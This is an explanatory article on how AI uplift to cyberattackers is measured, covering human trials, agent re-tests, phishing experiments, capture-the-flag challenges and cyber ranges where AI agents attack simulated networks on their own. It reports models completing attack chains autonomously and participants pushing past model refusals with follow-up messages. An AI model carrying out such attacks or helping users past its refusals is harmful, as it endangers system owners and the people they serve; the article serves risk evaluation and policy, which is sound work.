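# AI-enabled cyberattack capability: how uplift to attackers is measured and why timeline estimates diverge

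## What does "uplift to attackers" mean, and what is a timeline estimate an estimate of?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter or disrupt a computer system without its owner's permission. Criminals do it for money, states to spy or sabotage, and some people for a cause. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read and write computer code, and attackers adopted them early. By January 2024, attackers of every kind and skill level were using AI to some degree, according to *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a report from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

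It is hard to tell how much AI models help attackers. Researchers try to measure this as uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with access to AI than the same attacker would without it. Agencies, researchers and AI developers also publish dates by which they expect AI to make serious attacks possible or common, and those dates range from a few months away to several years. Some of the spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because people use "uplift" for different measurements and estimate dates for different events.

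### The steps of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the means of attack (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery) and uses a weakness to get in (exploitation). The attacker then secures a lasting foothold (installation), keeps a channel open for sending instructions to the compromised system (command and control), and does what the attack was for, such as copying files or locking them for ransom.

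The weakness is often a vulnerability, a flaw in a system. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of it. If no fix exists yet, the flaw is a zero-day, and finding one can take experts months. Attackers often don't need zero-days, because many system owners are slow to install existing fixes. They can also target people instead of software through social engineering, such as talking someone into giving up a password.

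*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the organisation SaferAI, treats an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose an attack has five steps, four with a 90% chance of success and one with a 20% chance. The attack succeeds about 13% of the time. If AI doubles the chance at the hard step, that rises to 26%. If AI instead makes one of the easy steps certain, it rises to just under 15%. That is why Rodriguez and colleagues look for the bottlenecks in a chain before they test a model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplication is a simplification, since real attackers repeat steps and sometimes partly succeed at them.

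Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real company, so they use stand-ins. A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a self-contained hacking exercise that the player solves by recovering a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network for trying out a multi-step attack safely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such ranges and acknowledges that they are easier than real networks because they have no active defenders (people or systems that notice an attack in progress and respond to it) and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

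### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

The simplest measure of uplift is a difference, the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it. The other common measure is a ratio, which also works for time, cost or the number of attacks. The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders, as these invented figures show.

| Invented task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
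|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |

AI helped far more on the easy task if uplift is measured as the difference in success rates, and far more on the hard task if it is measured as their ratio. Both measures are correct, but they suit different purposes. A police force counting victims would look at the difference, because over a thousand attempts at each task, AI adds 200 break-ins on the easy one and 40 on the hard one. Whoever guards the hard target would look at the ratio, because successful attacks on it have become five times as common. The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Failures fall by a third on the easy task, from 60% to 40%, but only from 99% to 95% on the hard one, so the ratio of failure rates shows AI helping more on the easy task.

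*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio as the main measure. It defines U as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone, and favors this measure partly because it has no units and so permits comparison between tasks. The table is a reason to be careful with such comparisons, because a U of 5 may describe a large change in the world or a very small one, depending on the starting rate.

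If nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This is a sensible warning sign but a crude measurement, because one success among a hundred people with AI gives the same infinite value as ninety successes would. Murray and colleagues face the same problem when they consider amateurs attacking heavily protected industrial sites. They assume that such attacks do not currently occur, so the baseline contains no attackers or attempts to multiply.

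Published results mix the two forms. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the research organisation RAND. It found that completion of the easiest attack chain rose by 18 points for novices and 5 points for technically trained participants. The speed-ups were 2.2 times for novices and 1.4 times for trained participants, though most of the trial's estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

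A higher chance of success per attempt is only part of what an attacker gains. Murray and colleagues estimate yearly harm from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They define two ratios from these four factors.

Efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

Volume uplift = (attempts × attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts × attackers, without AI)

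Increases in the success rate and in the number of attempts multiply. If AI makes each attempt 1.5 times as likely to work and lets the same people make four times as many attempts, the number of successful attacks rises sixfold, but a test that records only success rates will show only a 1.5-fold increase. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Britain's NCSC emphasises throughput. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency and unlikely to change their goals. Murray and colleagues also look for "target uplift", the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims, but have no simple equation for it.

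Any of these numbers could be zero or negative, since a model can waste a person's time with confident wrong answers. For that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". It also points out that organisations use "uplift" inconsistently. AISI reserves the word for help to people with bad intentions, while RAND researchers have applied it to any gain in human performance. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, has meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

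### Compared with what, and for whom

Every figure so far depends on what "without AI" means. Vaccaro and colleagues want the comparison group to have search engines, open documents and ordinary software, because a determined person would use them anyway. Without these tools, the comparison group performs unrealistically badly, and the measured uplift includes the benefit of facts that a web search would have found.

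Measured uplift depends on whether the baseline includes earlier AI models. Suppose novices succeed at some task 10% of the time with a search engine and existing tools, 30% with last year's model and 35% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 25 points over the search engine and tools, but 5 points over last year's model. A company deciding whether to release the new model has some reason to use the 5-point figure, since attackers already have the old one. The 25-point figure is the one needed to assess how AI has changed the threat. If developers only compare each release with the one before, a long run of 5-point increases may never look alarming. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who run trials of this kind, one of whom called this a "boiling frog" problem.

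The choice of baseline matters because developers write it into their rules. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. One cyber threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is defined by "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. If those tools include the AI models already on the market, the threshold becomes harder to reach with each new release. An OpenAI threshold for biological and chemical threats, quoted in the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, instead compares against the tools available in 2021. Murray and colleagues use as their baseline a world in which attackers get negligible benefit from AI, and they estimate it mostly from incident data that predate wide adoption of AI. That baseline becomes more dated every year, and new incident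 data can't update it because attackers now have AI.

Uplift also depends on who receives it. Murray and colleagues borrow a five-level scale of operations that runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The threshold about "material uplift" refers to a "moderately skilled actor", with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades tasks instead of people, from apprentice level (under a year's experience) to expert level (typically ten years or more). For most purposes, distinguishing four groups is enough: novices, technically trained people who do not attack systems for a living, experts, and state teams.

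What attackers gain from AI depends on their skill and resources. A novice has the most room to improve but may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. An expert who would have succeeded anyway saves time. A state team can use its own money, specialists and data to adapt a model to its needs. In May 2025 the NCSC still expected that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term, while most other groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models.

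The NCSC's January 2024 table, now mainly of historical interest, shows that expected uplift does not always rise or fall steadily with skill. For malicious software and exploits, the agency expected "moderate uplift" for the least skilled attackers, "minimal uplift" for organised criminals and ordinary state teams, and a "realistic possibility of uplift" for the most capable states, which might hold enough malware to train a model on. It expected the least skilled to gain nothing in lateral movement, which means getting from one machine in a network to the next. It also marked two of the novices' ratings "from low base". Significant uplift from a low base can still leave a novice far less capable than a professional criminal who gets none.

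Uplift also depends on a person's skill at using AI, not just their skill at hacking. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for a complete novice who has never used generative AI, and possibly a good deal for the same person after six months of practice. Another complained that people confuse how well attackers can use a model today with how well they would use it some years after its release. A trial can measure today's use, but decisions about release usually depend on later use, which has to be forecast.

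### When the AI does the work

All of this assumes that a person does the work with advice from a model. An AI agent is a model that runs tools itself and takes many steps towards a goal without a prompt for each. In April 2026, a RAND team gave the challenges from the earlier trial to such an agent, Anthropic's coding product Claude Code. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The humans gave simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and dealt with processes that had hung. In the earlier trial, people with 2025 chatbots and eight hours almost never solved the harder challenges.

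Suppose an AI agent succeeds 90% of the time, no matter who starts it. The uplift is 90 percentage points for a novice who would never have succeeded alone, 60 for a trained person who would have succeeded 30% of the time, and 5 for an expert who would have succeeded 85% of the time. The agent does the same work in all three cases, so the uplift differs only because each person's chance of succeeding without it differs. The 90% success rate therefore describes the AI better than any of the uplift figures.

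Vaccaro and colleagues have a way to tell when a study has reached this point. They ask for three conditions where most trials have two: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The synergy ratio is the score of people with AI divided by the better of the other two scores. A ratio above 1 means the person and the model score higher together than either does alone. If the model is the stronger of the two, a ratio of 1 means the person adds nothing, and a ratio below 1 means the person lowers the score.

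Once an agent can carry out an attack without a person, the useful measures are how often it succeeds, how much each success costs, how many copies someone can run at once, and who can get access to it. Rodriguez and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2025, when they proposed tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track the price of groceries. Uplift in the original sense now depends on access. The people who can solve the RAND challenges, for example, are roughly those who can install Claude Code. However, nobody was defending the targets in those challenges, and Sperisen and colleagues themselves argue that future tests need active defenders.

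### Five events that a timeline can date

A timeline estimate attaches a date to an event, and the published estimates attach theirs to at least five:

1. A model passes a test, such as a CTF or a cyber range.
2. A developer declares that a model has crossed a capability threshold.
3. An ordinary attacker can obtain the capability, through a public product, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), or a criminal who sells access.
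4. A real attack uses it.
5. Total harm rises above what it would have been without AI.

Test results are the easiest to date but provide the least information about harm. After Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, succeeded on one of AISI's ranges, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access, but that nobody could claim the same for well-defended ones. A threshold declaration is a company's decision, and its date depends on the wording of the rule as well as on the model. Availability can come after a test result, if the developer restricts the model, or before it, as with the RAND result, which involved a product already on general sale.

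Timeline estimates usually define attackers' real-world use of AI too loosely. Attackers were using AI for phishing (sending deceptive messages) by the start of 2024, so "the first AI-enabled attack" either happened years ago or has yet to happen, depending on what the AI has to do in it. A rise in harm is the hardest event to put a date on, because that requires a baseline for harm across society, and because defenders use AI too.

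Researchers who test models mostly date the first of these events. AISI, for example, estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Security agencies mostly date the last two. In 2026 the head of the NCSC warned that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* from RUSI, a London defence institute. Because the two estimates date different events, a model passing every test on AISI's list in 2026 would not show that the NCSC forecast was too late or too early.

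One agency's dates can look inconsistent when they refer to different events. In November 2026 the NCSC's news release *Cyber chief* referred to AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The same month, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported the agency's warning of a possible surge in incidents within months. The first date is for one kind of attack on one kind of target and the second is for total incidents, so both could turn out right. Martin adds that experts had seen far more vulnerabilities coming to light but no matching rise in exploitation. He also cites a June alert in which the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that AI would transform cyber attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". "Transform"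 could refer to any of the five events, and nobody can judge the forecast right or wrong until someone specifies which.

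## What do trials with human participants show?

Nobody can observe uplift directly in a single person. Someone who has broken into a practice network with a chatbot's help already knows the way in, so a second attempt without the chatbot proves little. Researchers therefore compare groups. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, give everyone the same tasks and time, and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or better programmers than people who don't, and either difference could explain a higher score. It evens out such differences apart from those left by chance, and statisticians can calculate how much chance might have contributed to the result.

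*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to evaluate misuse: automated tests, expert red-teaming (specialists probing a model for dangerous abilities) and human uplift trials. Trials measure uplift most directly because they include people working without the model, but few trials concern hacking. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 studies with the researchers they interviewed. Biology was the most common subject, and only seven of the 16 were about misuse by attackers of any kind.

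### RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute

AISI commissioned RAND to study how AI affects what non-expert attackers can do. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges made up three complete attack chains, one of them easier than the others, and participants had eight hours. Some were novices, and others were "technical" participants, who were more skilled than novices but below expert level. Half could use AI chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI.

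Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The gains of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants come from the easiest chain. Differences in chain completion were generally not statistically significant at either skill level, and neither were the speed-ups of 2.2 and 1.4 times. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe the results as "limited evidence".

The speed figures are also limited because they cover only people who finished, and random assignment doesn't ensure that the finishers in each group were comparable. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, the finishers with AI would include slower people, and the true speed-up for a given person could be larger than 2.2.

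Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices a mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going, and helped them less at every later step. If the hard step comes late in a chain, early help barely changes the chance of completing the chain, but it can still lead more people to keep trying instead of giving up early. This reading fits two of the team's recommendations, that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that companies prepare for more persistent ones.

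Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals slowed people down. The trial therefore measured the models with their developers' safeguards in place, and comparing participants with and without AI cannot separate how much the models helped from how much the refusals hindered.

### How an 18-point gain can be insignificant

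An improvement of 18 points sounds large, but a group of a few dozen people can produce a gap of that size by luck. The numbers in this example are invented, although 157 people split evenly between two skill levels and two conditions would make groups of about this size. Suppose 40 novices have AI and 40 do not, and that 40% of the first group and 22% of the second complete the chain. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that luck introduces into the gap, is

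√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates and n is the number of people in each group. With 0.40, 0.22 and 40, it comes to 0.10, or about 10 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −2 to +38 points. Researchers usually call a result significant when this interval excludes zero, and here it does not.

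A statistically insignificant result does not mean that AI had no effect. The interval in the example is equally compatible with AI doing nothing and with AI raising completion from 22% to 60%, so the result is no reassurance that chatbots don't help novices.

Statisticians call a trial's chance of detecting an effect that really exists its power. If AI truly raised completion from 22% to 40%, a trial with 40 people per group would return a significant result only about 43% of the time. Researchers often aim for 80%, which requires about

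n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. (The 7.84 combines the 5% significance level with the 80% target.) The square in the denominator is what makes small effects expensive, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Completion without AI | Completion with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 60% | about 22 |
| 22% | 40% | about 100 |
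| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 60% | 65% | about 1,470 |

As the last row shows, a trial of 157 people has little chance of confirming a 5-point gain like the one RAND observed among technical participants. The claim that novices gain more than technical participants is even harder to confirm, because it compares two uncertain gains. If the technical groups in the example also had 40 people each, and 65% of one group and 60% of the other completed the chain, the 13-point difference between the novice and technical gains would have a margin of error of about 29 points.

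The failure of nearly all participants on the harder chains is also weaker evidence than it looks. If none of 40 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%. Although negligible in a laboratory, that rate would be worrying if thousands of people were trying.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report the size of an effect with its interval instead of a yes-or-no verdict, which would prevent most of these misreadings. It also recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. At that level, the 18-point example would need about 170 people per group. A stricter level reduces false alarms, which makes sense in a science where many published findings have failed to replicate. But for a developer deciding whether to release a model, missing a real gain may be a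 worse mistake than a false alarm.

One way to get more from a small sample is to record partial progress as well as success or failure. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues counted how many steps people completed. Their 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Novices with the code completed a statistically significant 0.88 more steps on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which treated each task as one data point, found no significant difference. It estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would outdo a random one without it, but the interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% that would mean no difference.

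Che and colleagues also found that, among people who worked both with and without the code, weaker performers benefited most. This matches RAND's pattern but calls for some caution, because people who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next. A bad result is partly bad luck, and that alone can make the weakest performers appear to gain the most.

### The same challenges, with agents

RAND's finding about the harder chains was soon out of date. In the re-test that Sperisen and colleagues published in June 2026, Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models solved every challenge in under an hour.

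The re-test overturns what a reader might have concluded from the trial in practical terms, that people without expertise can't carry out such attacks. Sperisen and colleagues now consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". The trial's own estimates still stand, because they describe how much chatbots helped people in late 2025.

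The re-test measured capability, not uplift, since it had no control group and no participants whose skill or patience varied. Comparing its results with the trial's control group gives a rough figure for uplift. Hardly anyone without AI completed the harder chains, and the agent solved every challenge, so the uplift on those chains for a novice who can run the agent would be close to 100 percentage points. This assumes that a novice would run it as RAND's researchers did. Their prompts were simple, but they knew that each task had a solution and could recognise a stuck process, which gave them an advantage over a real beginner. That advantage is probably small with an agent this capable, but nobody has measured it.

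RAND also changed two things at once in the re-test. The agent used a newer model than the chatbots did, and it could run tools itself. The re-test therefore can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. If running tools mattered most, the trial may have understated what 2025 models could already do for an attacker who used them as agents.

A smaller problem is that the time and cost of at least one run are too low as measures of the full task. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. The total bill was under $20, so correcting for this would hardly change the conclusion.

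### People working with agents

A trial from November 2026 supplies some of what the re-test lacked. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a study of penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers sorted them into 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to an AI coding agent. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated network, and earned 1 to 8 points for each weakness they demonstrated, depending on its severity.

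Participants with AI scored 66 points on average, and those without it scored 27. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher. If AI made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4 times in 10,000. Skill varies greatly in this kind of work, and pairing people of similar skill removed much of that variation, which allowed such a small study to reach a clear result. The effect was also large, with 13 of the 20 people with AI getting past the network's outer zone into its internal systems, compared with 3 of the 20 without.

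Any of several design choices could have widened the gap between those 50 points and RAND's 18, so the two figures don't show that AI became about three times as helpful in a year. Yu and colleagues gave an agent to people with penetration testing experience, while RAND gave chatbots to novices and technical participants. Yu and colleagues also chose a set-up that would rarely refuse authorised security work, and their control group could not use any language model.

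The researchers also ran the agent on its own, which makes this one of the few studies with all three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for. Alone, the agent scored 76, higher than the average for people working with it. The synergy ratio is about 0.87, so adding a human lowered the score slightly on average. However, most of the people with AI got inside the network, which the agent alone never did.

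Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper penetration still needs human involvement. The evidence is thin, because they ran the agent alone only once. An agent with a 50% chance of getting inside on each attempt would fail a single run half the time. Twenty solo runs, to match the 20 people, would have settled the question at little cost.

The participants' handling of the agent gives the claim better support. When the agent reported to one participant that it had exhausted its options, the participant told it to keep looking more widely, and it then reached the internal systems. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. The agent that worked alone spent its time on a target where it found many weaknesses but no way further in. A participant who had started with the same target moved the agent to another when progress stalled. These interventions don't take deep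 technical knowledge, so a slightly better agent, or a simple instruction not to give up, might make them unnecessary.

The average gain in this trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps the most skilled attackers. The highest score in the study, 158, went to a participant working without AI, and the best score with AI was 135. Participants without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

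### Comparisons without random assignment

Competitions provide much larger samples. NeuroGrid was a 72-hour capture-the-flag event with 36 challenges in nine subject areas, held on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for practising hacking. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

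With this many teams, luck is very unlikely to explain the 27-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 9 points. But the teams chose which group to be in. Teams that enter a competition with a working AI agent may be more skilled or more committed than teams that sign up out of curiosity, and they might have solved more challenges even without the agent. Adding more self-selected teams would narrow the margin of error but would not fix this problem.

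AI also seemed to help the strongest teams in the competition less. Across all teams, the AI-assisted ones had 3.2 times the solve rate of the human-only ones, but among the top 5% the ratio fell to 1.69, and the best human-only team beat the best AI-assisted team. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) gives the solve rates of the top teams as 27% with AI and 16% without. The pattern agrees with RAND's tentative evidence that less skilled people gain more. However, the top 5% of 120 teams is only six teams. The contest also had eight times as many human-only teams as AI-assisted ones, and the best of a larger group tends to score higher.

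Weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that they often got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box attributes this to limited oversight and limited fluency with the tools. Its president concluded that companies should train their security staff to direct AI agents. The company has an interest in training, and it ran the event and analysed the results itself, though the advice may still be good.

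*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice who used an AI framework for almost a year, and compared their results with those of 29 contestants from the previous year's competition. A study of one person can describe how a beginner learns with AI, but it can't estimate uplift because the result might depend on the individual.

Meta ran an early uplift study that is now mainly of historical interest. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither change was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished a whole challenge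 in either hour.

Everyone in Meta's study worked without AI first. Practice may have improved their results in the second hour, while tiredness or running late for a meeting may have worsened them. Wan and colleagues name practice and overrunning into meetings as possible distortions. A crossover design addresses such order effects by starting half the participants with AI and half without, then swapping them. It also needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses this design to study whether AI helps software developers repair vulnerabilities. Its researchers calculated in advance that 60 valid participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect.

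The null result of 2024 was a fair description of one chatbot at the time. It is weak evidence that AI does not help attackers today, because the model studied could not break into a vulnerable machine when the same team let it act alone.

### When the participants are the targets

In phishing experiments, participants receive the attack instead of carrying it out. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups and recorded how many clicked a link in an email. (Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person.) The click rates were 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person helped produce.

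The uplift these numbers show depends on what the attacker would have done without AI. For someone who could only have sent generic emails, AI raises the click rate from 12% to 54%. An expert gets 54% without AI and 54% or 56% with it, which is no clear gain. With about 25 people per group, the 42-point gap between AI and generic emails has a margin of error of roughly 23 points, so it is well clear of zero. The comparison between AI and the experts has a margin of about 28 points, so the AI could have been considerably better or worse.

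Automation lets an expert reach more targets, a gain that click rates don't measure. Researching and writing to each target takes a person time, but an automated system can do it for thousands of people. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. This is volume uplift in Murray and colleagues' sense. The estimate comes from an economic model, whereas the click rates were observed.

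Such experiments are hard to repeat on a larger scale because a realistic test requires deceiving people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead asked participants how suspicious various emails looked, since sending tailored attacks to real targets would raise substantial ethical concerns. Wan and colleagues used AI models as the victims. Both substitutes are reasonable, but they measure less directly whether an attack would fool a real target, because people asked to judge an email are already on their guard and an AI victim may not behave like a person.

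### What the volunteers and the laboratory leave out

Researchers use students, professionals and other volunteers in place of criminals and spies, and Paskov and colleagues point out that the volunteers' motives, incentives and constraints differ from those of real attackers. It is unclear which way this distorts the results. A criminal can work on a target for months instead of eight hours, which leaves more time to learn to use AI well. But criminals can also buy tools and stolen passwords from each other, which reduces their need for a chatbot.

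Trials can cover only a few attack routes. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on routes nobody studied. Another, who was working on a cybersecurity trial, worried that the laboratory tasks might not resemble real attacks closely enough for the measured uplift to matter.

Keeping AI away from a control group is usually harder than keeping an experimental drug away from one, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Suppose AI raises the completion rate from 22% to 40%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's rate rises to 26.5%, and the measured gain falls from 18 points to 13.5. Some researchers hand out locked-down laptops to prevent this, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that participants will admit to using AI. Participants also know whether they have AI, which may itself make them try harder or persist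 longer. The gain for RAND's novices came partly from motivation, and that effect could be a real part of how AI helps attackers or a side effect of being in an experiment.

Participants also vary in how skilled they are at using AI, which can distort a comparison if one group happens to have more skilled users. Researchers can test for this skill beforehand, train everyone to the same level, or balance the groups, as Yu and colleagues did by considering experience with language models when forming pairs.

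Developers can also change a model while a trial is running. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that nominally the same model was refusing far more requests by the time of the interview than when the study was being planned. In a three-month trial, early and late participants may be using different products without anybody knowing. Some researchers want developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, with safeguards that the researchers can hold constant. Comparing a group that uses a safeguarded model with a group that uses the same model without safeguards would show how much protection the safeguards provide, but usually only the developer can make that possible with a closed model.

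### The delay before publication

A trial takes months to run and more months to publish, and AI models change in the meantime. RAND's participants used the leading models of August 2025 and finished in January 2026, and the results were published on 28 May. The re-test in April showed that the harder challenges were easy for an agent, so newer models had made the trial's most reassuring finding out of date before it was published. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would have grown almost fourfold between August and May.

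Journals publish results more slowly. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reported the phishing experiment's click rates in December 2024, and the journal version came out in June 2026. A policymaker who waited for the journal version would have read about AI systems that were at least 18 months old.

Some trial results are never published. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees in the summer of 2025. Nine had been published and four were under review, but the researchers behind the other three did not expect to publish them, for commercial or security reasons. When AI developers summarise their own trials in the documents that accompany a new model, they often omit basic facts. One interviewee complained that readers could not tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice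 exam or planned a complex operation.

The samples are unlikely to grow enough to make up for this. The median among those 16 studies was 110 participants, about half of what the 18-point example would require for a reliable answer, and people with security skills are expensive to recruit. Researchers also can't simply repeat a trial when a new model comes out, because the original participants have seen the tasks and new ones would have had another year's practice with AI. RAND's team could carry out its re-test within months of the trial because the re-test needed no participants.

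## How is AI tested when it attacks without human help?

To test AI without human participants, evaluators give an AI agent a goal, a computer to work from and a token budget, which limits how many tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) it can read and write in one attempt. They then record how far the agent gets on its own. Most of these tests are either isolated challenges, which each require one or two skills, or cyber ranges, where the agent has to combine many skills in a long attack.

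### Isolated challenges

AISI's main set of isolated challenges has 96 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the easiest as suited to someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. AISI uses 70 of the tasks for comparisons with older models, and only eight of those are at expert level.

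A model gets no credit for coming close to the hidden text. AISI typically gives a model five attempts at each task and averages the results. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Success per attempt understates what a patient attacker could do, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

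1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a joint study by the security company Wiz Research and the testing laboratory Irregular, counts a challenge as solved even when agents completed it in only 30% to 60% of runs. That is reasonable if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, but on a monitored network each failure gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

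Irregular has also proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In the joint study, runs on the challenges that the model solved less reliably cost about $2 each, so at success rates of 30% to 60%, each success cost roughly $3.30 to $6.70. These figures cover only the use of the model. Building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying someone to supervise it would cost extra.

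### Ranges and the steps within them

A model can do well at individual tasks and still fail at an attack, and ranges test for this. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that can write code or analyse a network but go wrong when they have to put such tasks in order or fix problems their own actions caused.

AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Evaluators record how many steps the agent completes, so a failed run still provides some information.

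In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. That is only slightly more than the 16 steps that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged across all its runs.

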